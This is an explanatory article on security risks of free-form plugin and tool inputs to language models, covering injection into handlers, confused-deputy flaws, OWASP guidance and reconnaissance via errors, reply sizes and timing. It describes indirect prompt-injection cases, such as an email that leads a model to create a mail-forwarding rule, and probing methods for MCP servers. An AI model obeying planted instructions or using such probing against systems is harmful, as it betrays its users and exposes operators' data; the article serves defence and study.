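# Reconnaissance and exploitation through free-form plugin inputs to language models

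## How a language model hands text to a plugin

A language model only produces text. To look up an order, read a file or send an email, it needs a plugin, which is a program the model can call to fetch data or take an action. People usually called these programs "plugins" in 2023 and now usually call them "tools".

Every plugin declares what input it takes. Some inputs are narrow, such as a date or an order number, while others are free-form, meaning the plugin accepts any text. Free-form inputs are convenient to build, but the code behind the plugin often passes the text to a database, an operating system or a web client, which may interpret it as instructions. Someone who can influence the text can then learn how the system works (known as reconnaissance), exploit a flaw in it, or trigger unauthorised actions. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers,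 warned about free-text plugin inputs in 2023, and the problem has since spread to servers that offer tools to any AI application that connects.

### One tool call, step by step

For example, a shop might run a support assistant on its website. The assistant is an application built around a language model, and it has one plugin, "orders", which looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds. The plugin has a single parameter (a named input), a text field called "request". A customer types, "Where is order 4417?"

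1. The application sends the model the customer's message together with the plugin's name, a plain-language description ("Look up, change or refund an order") and its schema. The schema is the machine-readable declaration of the parameters and their constraints, usually in a format called JSON Schema. This one declares a single required field, "request", of type text.
2. The model replies with a tool call: the name "orders" and an argument, meaning the value for the parameter in this one call. The argument might be "status of order 4417".
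3. The application forwards the call to the plugin.
4. The plugin's handler, the code that receives the arguments and does the work, finds the order and returns a result.
5. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes an answer for the customer or makes another call.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the same loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own and never receives the handler's code. It gets the schema and, later, the result.

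The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, moves the plugin into a separate program called a tool server. In the standard's July 2026 revision, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines a "tools/list" request, which an application uses to discover what a server offers, and a "tools/call" request, which carries the tool's name and arguments. The steps stay the same, but the application and the handler may come from developers who have never met.

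A plugin's errors return to the model the same way its results do. The MCP standard recommends that applications pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* advises developers to write instructive errors instead of a bare "failed", and notes that the model may relay the problem to the user. This advice is sensible for reliability, but following it can reveal details from inside the plugin to strangers.

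### What reads the text next

"status of order 4417" is just text as long as only people and models read it. But the handler has to act on it, and most of the ways it can do so involve another program that parses input by its own rules.

| What the order handler does | Program that reads the text | How that program reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the table of orders | Database | As part of a query in SQL, the common database language |
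| Runs a converter to make a PDF invoice | Operating system's command shell | As part of a command |
| Opens a saved invoice | File system | As a path to a file |
| Fetches the courier's tracking page | Web client | As a network address |

Each of these programs gives some characters a special meaning. Suppose a customer named O'Brien asks for her orders, and the handler builds its query by pasting her name between single quotation marks. The apostrophe ends the quoted name early, so the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the query, fails, and returns an error. Ms O'Brien caused this error by accident, but an attacker would include the apostrophe deliberately and choose the text after it carefully.

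Fields like this are common, and often deliberate. One example in the MCP standard is a cloud database tool with a text field for "the SQL query to execute". OpenAI's guide describes a category of "custom tools" that take an arbitrary string, and its example tool runs whatever Python code it receives. Those tools look dangerous, but the shop's "request" field looks like it takes an ordinary sentence, and a developer reviewing the schema would have to open the handler to find out where that text goes.

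### Why the model's arguments are untrusted

The model can break the shop's query even when it works as intended, as it did when it copied Ms O'Brien's name correctly. This partly answers an objection the shop's developer might raise, that the model writes the argument, not the customer, and that a model that works properly would not write anything harmful.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) give the more general reason in *The Stochastic Deputy*: a model's arguments depend on everything in its context window, the text available to it when it generates output. In a support assistant, that text includes the customer's messages and probably also product reviews, delivery notes and old emails, and outsiders wrote most of it. By contrast, when one conventional program calls another, the caller's source code fixes which values it sends, so an attacker who wants different values must change the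 code or steal a password.

The model also has little basis for judging whether an input is safe, because it receives the tool's schema but not the handler's code. The schema for a "request" field, for example, does not show that a shell will read the text. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers on GitHub. About 65% stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% included a security restriction or guidance against misuse.

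Checking the argument against the schema also does little to protect a free-form field. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a strict mode that makes a model's arguments conform to the schema. This limits what the model can put in a field that takes a date or an order number from 1 to 999,999, but the schema for "request" allows any text, including hostile text.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) places the handler inside the application's trust boundary and the model outside it, as an "untrusted parser". A handler should therefore treat an argument the way a web server treats a form filled in by a stranger. The MCP standard requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but it cannot define a valid "request" for the shop. The shop would also have trouble defining one, because a single field does the work of three functions.

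### Three routes to the field

An attacker who is a customer, or poses as one, can type into the shop's chat and ask for something that will put the attacker's chosen text into "request". This often takes no trickery, because the assistant is meant to pass customers' words to the plugin. If the shop has told the model to refuse certain requests, the attacker can try prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, training material from a company that makes security-testing software, advises developers to treat any interface they give to a model as open to the public.

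In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the assistant. They plant text where the assistant will read it while serving somebody else, such as in a product review or a delivery note. *ToolFence* (2026) defines injection as occurring when the model interprets text supplied as task data as a reason to change its later tool calls or their arguments. In PortSwigger's example, an email asks the reader to forward all their mail to a third person. The user asks only for a summary of the email, but the model also creates the forwarding rule. The call runs in the victim's session with the victim's permissions, so in a system that gives customers different rights, this route is more dangerous than an attack through the chat.

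A language model can obey instructions in a product review because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this process does not distinguish the developer's instructions from a stranger's text. A database can keep instructions and data apart because the two play different roles in how it works. Training and careful labelling can make a language model better at telling them apart, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate them.

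Models have improved, but unevenly. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models of the kind that companies use for high-volume work attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. One flagship model never attempted it, but some others often did. The test counted attempts inside a sandbox, so it does not measure how many real systems would have let the call through. Even a good score should give the shop only limited reassurance, because an attacker can plant as many reviews as the shop will publish. Baig and colleagues note that passing a number of trials puts a bound on the failure rate but does not rule failure out.

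An attacker may be able to skip the model and call the tool server directly. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains that an MCP server is a web interface that accepts requests from any client able to send them. If the shop runs its order plugin as a remote server and doesn't require a login, a short script can put any text into "request". In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 3,233 (about 41%) exposed their tools with no authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home addresses. Such a remote script can't reach servers that run on the user's own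 machine as part of the application, though planted text can still reach them through the model.

The direct route affects where a defence should sit. Shi and colleagues wrote security guidance into tool descriptions and had the model review its own calls before making them. In their tests, only 0.13% of attacks with malicious prompts then succeeded. That rate is impressive, but it applies only to attacks that pass through a model. A script that calls the server directly can ignore the description, so only a check in the server or in front of it covers all three routes.

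### Source, sink and taint

Security researchers describe what happens inside the handler with two older terms, source and sink. A source is where outside input enters a program, and a sink is an operation that becomes dangerous when an attacker controls its input. In the shop's plugin, the source is the "request" parameter, and the sinks are the operations in the table above (running a query or command, opening a file, and fetching an address). In taint analysis, the analyst marks the input at the source and follows it through the code to see which sinks it reaches.

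A taint-style vulnerability is a path from source to sink without an adequate check. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such paths automatically, treating every handler parameter as a source and raising an alert only when the input can reach a sink without passing through a step that makes it safe. A handler with both a text field and a database is therefore not necessarily vulnerable. The shop's handler could send the query and the customer's name to the database separately, a technique called a parameterised query, and the database would then treat the apostrophe in Ms O'Brien's name as part of the name. Developers can repair the path in the handler even though they cannot stop a model from being fooled.

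In two published cases, tools used input without adequately checking it. *Markdownify* is an MCP server that converts web pages to plain text. According to Shi and colleagues, its vulnerable handler checked only that the web address field was not empty before fetching the page, so an attacker could point the server at addresses on its own private network, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists the other case, CVE-2025-52573 (a CVE number is a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability), in which arguments from a model under prompt injection reached a shell command without being sanitized.

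Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is to run commands. If a tool is advertised as executing any code it receives, that is its intended behavior, so there is no unintended path to find. Connecting such a tool to a public chat may still be a terrible idea, but taint analysis can't be used to decide who should be allowed to use it and for what.

### The confused deputy

Even if the shop fixes every path to a sink, the plugin still has permissions that its users lack. Its database account can read every order and its payment key can refund any of them, while a customer is entitled only to her own.

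*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account of this problem, describes a compiler that customers of a timesharing company used on a shared computer. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

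Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output, which was correct. The compiler had permissions from both the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was to have the customer supply a token instead of a file name. The token identifies the file and carries the customer's own permission to write to it, so a customer without access to the billing file would have had no token to give.

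*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack using the set $R$ of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The attack occurs when an agent $a$ accesses a resource $r$ for a user $u$, with $(u, r) \notin R$ but $(a, r) \in R$. In the shop, a customer asks about order 4418, which belongs to a neighbour. The number is well formed and the query is properly built, but the database checks the permissions of the plugin's account, which may read everything, so the assistant gives the customer the neighbour's address.

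A language model makes this harder to repair. Hardy's compiler was a fixed program, so its programmers could change it to keep its two authorities separate. Baig and colleagues call the model a "stochastic deputy": it has more authority than the request needs, nothing guarantees that it selects correctly, and it receives instructions and data through one channel. David C calls it "inherently confusable". Both conclude that ordinary code outside the model has to enforce the limit. For the shop, this means the handler takes the customer's identity from the login and checks it against the order, whatever the "request" field contains.

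### Three kinds of harm

An attacker who reaches the field can do three different things with it, often one after another.

Most attacks begin with *learning about the system*. If the handler returns the database's raw error after the O'Brien query, the reply may reveal which database the shop uses and the names of its tables. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, includes listing a server's capabilities among an attacker's goals, because it helps the attacker choose targets worth the effort.

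*Exploiting a flaw in the handler* means sending text through an unchecked path to a sink, such as a database or shell, so that it does something the developer never intended. *Triggering a working function without permission* doesn't require a flaw in the handler. For example, the refund code can run as written, with a valid order number and a sensible amount, and still send money to someone who isn't entitled to it.

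The fixes also differ. A parameterised query handles the apostrophe in Ms O'Brien's name but leaves the neighbour's order readable. A permission check protects that order, but the shop may still send its table names to anyone who types an odd character.

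## 2023: the first plugins and the OWASP warning

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. With a plugin switched on, ChatGPT could look up live information or use another company's service instead of relying only on its training data. Expedia, Instacart, Slack, Zapier and eight other organisations built the first plugins, and OpenAI opened a waiting list for other developers.

### How a ChatGPT plugin worked

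To build a plugin, a developer needed a web API (an interface through which programs send requests to a service) and two files describing it. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's launch announcement, shows that the first file, the manifest, contained the plugin's name, one description for people and another for the model, the login method, and a link to the second file. The second file, written in OpenAPI, a standard format for documenting web APIs, listed the plugin's operations and the data each one took. OpenAI's sample manifest, for a to-do list plugin, set the login method to "none".

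When a user switched on a plugin, ChatGPT put the plugin's documentation into the model's context, and the model chose the calls and filled in the fields. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces a simplified version of the plugin files for the travel site Kayak. The specification declares a flight's starting point as a "string", meaning any text, and explains in English what belongs there. Any check that the text named a place had to happen on Kayak's server.

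OpenAI ran the model, but each developer ran their own handler. Iqbal and colleagues report that OpenAI required plugins to use encrypted connections, to ask for confirmation before requests that might change a user's data, and to have users log in if the plugin acted on their behalf. None of the rules they report covers how a handler should check an argument before using it.

OpenAI was stricter with the two open-ended plugins it hosted itself. Its web browser could retrieve pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter ran the model's Python in a sandbox with no internet access. Before the launch, OpenAI's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions.

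Outside developers could build an open-ended plugin very quickly. Simon Willison runs Datasette, an open-source project for publishing data online, which already had an interface for running SQL database queries. *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (Willison, 2023), posted the day after the announcement, describes connecting ChatGPT to that interface. The model could already write SQL, so Willison didn't have to define a separate operation for every question a user might ask.

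### What an early evaluation found

Iqbal and colleagues studied 268 plugins that were in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, plus a few later ones. They first listed ways that users, plugins and the ChatGPT platform might attack one another, drawing partly on earlier research on websites, phones and smart-home devices. Then they read each plugin's manifest and specification to see which attacks might apply. If a plugin looked risky, they installed it and tried the suspicious function in ChatGPT. They revised the list when they found a new attack or learned that one they had imagined wouldn't work.

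The researchers counted plugins capable of risky behaviour, whether or not the developer meant any harm, and didn't attack anyone. They found 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could hijack users' accounts on other services, and six that could take over the ChatGPT session itself.

ChatSSHPlug, a plugin for managing remote servers, asked users for their passwords or private keys. The description of AMZPRO, which helped people write Amazon listings, included an instruction to always reply in English. When AMZPRO was enabled but not in use, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English. The description of Expedia's plugin included an instruction to use it for any travel query, and ChatGPT did so without asking the user, even when two rival travel plugins were installed.

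Most of these risks are to users from plugins, whereas an attacker who sends hostile text to a handler threatens the plugin. The study is still relevant to free-form input. A plugin could declare a parameter that takes the user's entire query when a few keywords would do, and would then receive any private information in the query. PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into documents, received login credentials that appeared in the researchers' test conversation, and they saw nothing in its specification that would limit personal information.

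Iqbal and colleagues also describe two attacks on plugins. A user could crash a plugin's server by sending input that triggers a known flaw in it. One plugin could also put altered data in its response, which the model would pass to another plugin as an argument. The researchers matched only one plugin to the first attack and two to the second. These low numbers aren't very reassuring, because the researchers read the plugins' public descriptions and not the handlers' code.

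When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI thanked them but concluded that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that users and plugins were at risk too. At least one plugin developer told them it had already reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

### Withdrawal and replacement

The plugins lasted about a year. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, users could not install plugins or start new conversations with them from 19 March 2024, though existing conversations could continue until 9 April. OpenAI replaced plugins with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services through "Actions". Actions had a similar structure to plugins, as Iqbal and colleagues note, so the free-text field remained after the plugin store closed.

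MCP later replaced Actions. OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025, according to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026). Zapier, a launch partner that connects different companies' software, now sends former users of its ChatGPT plugin to an MCP server that reaches more than 9,000 apps.

OpenAI has also revived the word "plugin" with a different meaning. In July 2026 it replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory, and its *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a plugin as a bundle that can include connected apps and written instructions for the model. The part that resembles a 2023 plugin is a tool inside one of those apps.

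OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* records that since June 2026 users have been able to choose whether these apps ask permission every time, before making any change, or only before important changes. A permission request could stop an unwanted refund in the earlier shop example. It would do less about hostile text in an order lookup, because the lookup changes nothing and looks routine to the person approving it.

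### "Insecure Plugin Design"

OWASP's 2023 list of the ten main risks for language model applications put "Insecure Plugin Design" (*LLM07*) seventh. This entry is about how developers build plugins. A separate entry on supply chains covers the risk of installing somebody else's bad plugin.

OWASP attributes free-text inputs to limited context size. To save space, it says, developers were likely to accept text from the model without validating it or checking its type. This is plausible for ChatGPT, where the documentation for every enabled plugin took up room in the model's context. A dozen parameters with descriptions take up much more room than one field called "request". But OWASP offers no measurements, and context size probably wasn't the only reason. Willison's plugin, for example, accepted SQL because the interface for running it already existed.

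The entry gives five common examples of the vulnerability. Three concern the form of the input:

- The plugin takes everything in a single text field instead of separate parameters, as the shop's "request" field does.
- It accepts configuration strings, which can override all of its settings.
- It accepts raw SQL or program code.

The other two concern permission. A plugin may check who is logged in but not whether that person is allowed to use it. Or it may treat everything the model sends as written by the user and act on it without further authorisation, a flaw that indirect prompt injection exploits.

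OWASP then describes five attack scenarios:

| What the plugin accepts | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The base web address of a weather service | Substitutes a site they control | Their own content enters the language model system |
| Any text, in one unchecked field | Learns from error messages, then uses a known flaw in third-party software | Code execution, data theft or wider permissions |
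| A connection string for a store of embeddings (numerical representations of documents) | Changes the name of the store or server | Access to embeddings they should not see |
| Part of an SQL query, as an "advanced filter" | Supplies SQL of their own | An attack on the database |
| Unchecked requests to manage code repositories | Uses indirect prompt injection | The repositories change owner and the user loses access |

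In the error-message scenario, reconnaissance leads to exploitation. If an error message reveals that the plugin uses software with a published flaw, the attacker doesn't need to discover a new one. The plugin's developer may not have written the faulty code, but they made the mistake of letting untrusted text reach it.

These scenarios are illustrations, with no named product, victim or date. They show how such an attack could work, but they are not evidence that anyone was carrying one out in 2023.

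### The order of preference for defences

OWASP ranks three ways of handling input. Wherever possible, a plugin should enforce strict parameters, with checks on their type and range. The shop could replace "request" with an action chosen from a list of three and an order number from 1 to 999,999. Where strict parameters aren't possible, the developer should add a second layer of typed calls, which parses the request and validates it before anything acts on it. Where the application needs free-form text, the developer should inspect the text carefully to make sure it doesn't call any harmful method.

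This order makes sense because a typed parameter defines what the plugin will accept, so an attack the developer didn't anticipate will usually fail the check. Such an attack is likely to pass an inspection of free text, which often means looking for what is forbidden.

Strict parameters would help much less in the repository scenario, where the repository name and the new owner can both be valid. The relevant advice for such cases comes later in OWASP's list, which recommends giving the plugin as few permissions as possible, authorising each action properly, and asking the user to confirm anything sensitive. Asking for confirmation partly conflicts with the entry's opening claim that the application has no control over a plugin's execution, because some program has to hold the call back while the user decides.

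### What the later lists say about tool inputs

OWASP's 2025 list no longer includes "Insecure Plugin Design". The Cyber Panel (2025), a security blog, reports that OWASP folded it into broader categories. The closest match is "Excessive Agency", which rose from eighth place on the 2023 list to sixth. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* doesn't mention a merger, but it covers many of the same problems. It defines the vulnerability as one that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, and attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

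One of OWASP's examples is a plugin that is meant to run one specific shell command but doesn't block others. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where they can. For instance, an application that needs to write a file should have a tool that only writes files, not one that can run any shell command.

The 2025 entry no longer mentions type or range checks, and it drops the order of preference. It refers developers to OWASP's general verification standard instead, with an emphasis on sanitising input. That seems like a loss, because the shop's developer would learn to split "request" into narrower tools but not what the order-number field should accept. The newer entry is more explicit about permissions. It tells developers to run each action with the rights of the user who asked for it, and to let the downstream system, not the model, decide what is allowed. In the shop, this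 would protect the neighbour's order.

Part of the old entry also fits under "Improper Output Handling", which covers applications that don't adequately validate model output. A tool call's argument is model output, so a handler that passes it unchecked to a shell has this problem too.

In the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, Excessive Agency climbed to third place and Improper Output Handling fell to tenth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the newer Excessive Agency entry still covers failure to filter input instructions, and that OWASP advises minimising the number of tools, their functions and their permissions. The security firm Citadelo says in its summary of the same edition that developers should also sanitise model output before it reaches a database or a shell.

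The evidence behind the list has improved since 2023. OWASP (2026) says that it drew on thousands of real incidents and tested its experts' judgment against them. Incident counts can still mislead, however. Prompt injection kept first place although it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks become public. The rise of Excessive Agency also doesn't show how often an unchecked text field was to blame, since the category includes tools with too many permissions and tools that act without approval.

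OWASP now has separate lists for agents and for MCP. In December 2025 it released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers systems in which a model plans and acts over many steps. The list's second entry is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", which Microsoft describes as the misuse of legitimate tools through means such as unsafe chaining and ambiguous instructions. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, gives the fifth entry as "Unexpected Code Execution". A single unchecked field could create either risk by letting an attacker misuse a working function or run code.

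The MCP list, which is still in beta, comes closest to the 2023 warning. Under "Command Injection & Execution", OWASP describes an agent that builds and runs commands, API calls or code from untrusted input without proper validation. The input may come from a user's prompt, retrieved content or third-party data. In another entry, on exposed secrets, OWASP warns that attackers may recover access tokens from debug traces. This is a more damaging form of the leak through error messages that it described in 2023.

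## How attackers map a plugin through its answers and errors

An attacker who finds a free-form field usually knows little about the program behind it. They want to know which tools exist, what parameters each tool takes, what software runs them, and which inputs change its behavior. OWASP's 2023 scenario about error messages starts after the attacker has found such a field.

Much of this reconnaissance looks like ordinary use, because customers also ask support assistants what they can do and mistype order numbers. The shop can't treat every such message as an attack, so it has to limit what the answers reveal.

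### Finding the tools

The easiest way to find a chatbot's tools is to ask it. In PortSwigger's training material, testers ask the model which interfaces it can reach, then ask for details of any that look interesting. The shop's assistant might reply that it can look up, change and refund orders, which the shop probably wants customers to know. A follow-up question might reveal the plugin's name and its single text field, "request", because the model has both in its context.

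The answer may be wrong, since a model can leave out a tool or describe one that doesn't exist. The shop can also tell the model not to discuss its tools, but PortSwigger advises against relying on such instructions because attackers can usually get around them.

An attacker who knows about a tool can't be sure of reaching it through a chat, because the model selects which tool to call and may pick a related one instead. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) studies attackers who try to copy the content behind a tool using only the assistant's public interface. Its attack, ToolSiphon, uses the descriptions of other tools to distinguish the target from them, and generates stand-in descriptions when the real ones aren't available. A leaked tool description is therefore useful even to an attacker who already knows the tool exists.

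An MCP server removes most of this guesswork. It answers a "tools/list" request with a machine-readable list of each tool's name, description and schema. In the Model Context Protocol specification's example, the reply lists a tool called "get_weather" with one required text field, "location", described as "City name or zip code". A script can read this directly, without relying on a model that might report it wrongly. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that attackers on traditional systems would have to scan for this information.

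In a July 2026 survey, Padilla ranked internet-facing servers by risk. The scanner recorded the names and descriptions of each server's tools, then scored the server from 0 to 100, based partly on those words and partly on whether the server accepted anonymous callers. An attacker could rank servers the same way without calling any of their tools.

A server can shorten the list for callers with fewer permissions. The current specification lets the list depend on the authorisation sent with the request, but not on the connection or earlier requests. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the server must also state with each list whether shared caches may store it. A server that filters its list should mark it "private", or a cache might give an administrator's list to a stranger.

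PortSwigger warns that a server may leave a tool off the list some users see without stopping them from calling it. An attacker could guess the tool's name or find it in old documentation, so the server has to check permissions on every call. Error messages can also reveal that a hidden tool exists if the server answers "unknown tool" to an invented name but "not allowed" to a hidden one.

### Parameters and the software behind them

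A direct caller can learn most details of a plugin's parameters from its schema. Publishing that a field takes an order number from 1 to 999,999 is usually harmless.

The problem is details that the caller doesn't need. *MCP-38* gives several examples: a schema can show which internal systems a server connects to, a description can name those systems, and a sample value can contain sensitive information. The shop's description, "Look up, change or refund an order", is harmless. Changing it to "Search the orders table on the old billing server" would help an attacker much more without making it any more useful to the model.

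An attacker who knows a program's version number can look up its published flaws. Since July 2026, MCP has required every server to answer a "server/discover" request with its supported protocol versions, its capabilities and its identity. The specification also recommends that servers identify themselves in every result. Applications need some of this information to choose a compatible version of the protocol. This information describes the tool server but not the database or PDF converter behind it. To identify those, an attacker usually has to send unusual input and study the response.

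### What a free-form field gives back

The raw error from Ms O'Brien's query can identify the shop's database because each product words its errors differently.

If the handler crashes, it may return a stack trace, a list of the functions running when it failed. A trace often includes file names, line numbers and the names of outside libraries. It can show an attacker how their text moved through the handler and which operation failed on it. File paths can also reveal the operating system, an account name and the server's folder layout.

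Some error messages contain credentials. For example, a library that fails to connect to a database may report the whole connection string, including the password. If the error handler passes that message on, whoever caused the failure receives the password. An attacker may then be able to log in without exploiting anything.

*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) suggests why MCP servers contain so much of this material. A single user question can trigger several tool calls whose intermediate steps are hard to observe, so developers add detailed logs, stack traces and temporary caches for debugging. The researchers examined 10,655 servers and found privacy-related information in 6,657. In 1,317, or about 12% of all the servers examined, they found feasible paths through which such information could leak into replies, logs or outgoing connections, but these were not observed leaks.

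A handler that suppresses every error message can still leak information through the size of its replies. Padilla used reply size to find a database flaw in a document-search tool without needing to read any of the documents. A query with added text produced a much larger reply than a normal query did, which showed that the added text had changed the query.

Response times can also reveal how a plugin handles an input. A handler that rejects an input immediately will usually answer faster than one that first searches a large table or contacts another machine. An attacker can compare response times even if the replies are identical.

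### How few questions an attacker needs

The size and delay of a plugin's response often reveal only a yes or a no, but a few dozen such answers can be enough to be dangerous.

Suppose the attacker wants the name of a table in the shop's database and has 1,000 candidates. They can't see the name, but they can test a condition of their choice and tell from the reply whether it is true. They sort the candidates alphabetically, ask whether the name is in the first half, and discard the half that doesn't contain it. Each answer halves the list, so $n$ answers can separate up to $2^n$ candidates. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten questions are enough.

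The attacker doesn't need a list of candidates either. If they know only that the name has eight lower-case letters, there are $26^8$ possibilities, or about 209 billion. That is between $2^{37}$ and $2^{38}$, so they can always find the name with 38 yes-or-no questions.

| What each reply reveals | Questions for 1,000 candidates | Questions for an eight-letter name |
|---|---|---|
| The name itself, in a detailed error | 1 | 1 |
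| Whether a chosen condition is true | 10 | 38 |
| Whether one complete guess is right | Up to 999 | Up to about 209 billion |

The difference between the last two rows matters to defenders. A field that accepts only an order number lets an attacker test one order at a time. To rule out half the list with one query, the attacker needs a field that accepts a condition covering many values. A flaw that lets text alter a database query makes this possible, as does a legitimate search feature with a filter such as "names before M".

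Real signals are noisier than this. Delay varies with network traffic, and a model between the attacker and the handler may reword the question. Suppose each answer is right only 90% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The attacker can ask each question seven times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 99.7% of the time. The chance that all 38 majority answers are right is then about 90%. The search now takes 266 questions, seven times as many as before, but a script can still ask them with little extra effort from the attacker.

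### What one survey of live servers found

Padilla ran automated tests on 414 of the servers in the July 2026 survey. One test sent malformed protocol messages, such as requests with no identifier or with an unknown method name. It produced findings on 52 servers, about 13% of those tested.

It isn't entirely clear what those 52 servers did wrong. Padilla describes a method that counts a finding when a server returns a stack trace, an internal path or a raw error instead of a standard error code, but reports that the servers accepted malformed messages without any error. Accepting bad input may be careless, but it doesn't necessarily reveal anything, so the 52 shouldn't be read as a count of leaked stack traces.

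Padilla also found exposed tokens on 18 servers, about 4%. This category includes access tokens, other credentials and internal configuration that appear in error messages, detailed logs or ordinary replies.

The survey's best example of a timing signal is a document-processing server with a tool that fetched any web address. Padilla gave it the address of the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal service that can supply credentials to programs running in the cloud. The reply took 11.9 seconds, against a baseline of 0.3 seconds. Padilla inferred that the server could reach the metadata service, which would be SSRF, but did not retrieve any data from it.

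The delay is good evidence that the server treated the two addresses differently, but weaker evidence that the metadata service answered. Such services normally reply quickly, so a wait of nearly 12 seconds could also mean that the connection attempt timed out. Padilla also describes the baseline inconsistently, as unreachable addresses in one passage and harmless requests in another. In either case, the tool accepted addresses it should have refused, and the fix limited it to approved domains.

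Padilla did all of this work alone, including the manual checks. The software gave each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100. Direct proof of code execution scored at least 85, a large delay scored 71 to 84, and a moderate delay scored 40 to 70. The reports left out findings that scored below 40, and Padilla manually reviewed those that scored 70 or higher. The thresholds are heuristics Padilla adjusted through experience, and the paper doesn't report how often each test was wrong. Padilla asks readers to treat the counts for individual tests as estimates.

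The sample also leaves out servers that refused every probe, went offline or gave replies the tests couldn't use. The percentages therefore describe only servers that answered an unknown client, and these may well be less carefully secured than the rest.

### Why models need detailed errors

The shop could stop many of these leaks by replacing every error with "request failed", but the model would then lose the feedback it needs to correct its calls.

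MCP has moved towards giving models more of this feedback. Its June 2025 revision divided errors into two kinds (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Protocol errors signalled to the application that a request had failed, while tool execution errors were returned in the tool's result. The revision listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool execution errors, so a developer could reasonably classify the same mistake as either.

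Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* proposes to resolve this ambiguity by treating all invalid arguments as tool execution errors. Its example is a flight-booking tool whose schema can require a date in the right format but can't require it to be in the future. According to the proposal, the coding assistant Cursor would typically choose a date in 2024 when the user gave only a day and month, then send the same failing call three times because the model never received an explanation of why the date was wrong. The proposal predicts that the change will help models complete more tasks with fewer retries. It doesn't discuss what attackers might learn from these error messages.

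The November 2025 revision adopted the change "to enable model self-correction", according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). The July 2026 revision keeps the rule and also lets applications pass protocol errors to the model. The specification's sample error states that a departure date must be in the future and includes today's date.

That message helps a model but is of almost no use to an attacker. Other failures that the specification puts in the same category, such as a failed request to another service, are harder to handle. The error text may come from a library that the tool's developer has never read closely. The specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, but its section on tools doesn't say which details to remove from an error.

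Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids the log messages that a server sends to an application from containing credentials, personal information or "internal system details that could aid attacks". A developer could sensibly apply the same rule to error messages. But the July 2026 revision also deprecated this kind of logging, so developers of new servers may never read the rule.

A protocol error may never reach the model, but an attacker who calls the server directly will see it. A developer who thinks only about what the model sees could put internal details in a protocol error and wrongly believe they are private.

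### What the official libraries do by default

Most developers rely on the error handling in MCP's software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building servers and clients, so the SDKs' defaults matter a great deal.

In version 1 of the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, if a tool failed for any reason, the library sent the text of the error to the model. The protocol's *What's new in v2* shows this for servers built on the library's lower-level interface. Developers could use this to send the model helpful messages, but the model also received error messages from the database.

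Version 2 separates messages meant for the model from crashes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, a developer who wants the model to read a message must raise a "ToolError". Any other failure counts as a crash, and the server then sends the model only a notice that the tool failed and writes the full trace to its log. The documentation says this is because the text of an unexpected error, such as SQL from a database library, may describe the server's internals.

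This is a good default because a developer has to choose to reveal something, but it will take time to spread. *What's new in v2*, written during the new version's beta period, promises continued security patches for version 1, so developers have no urgent need to switch.

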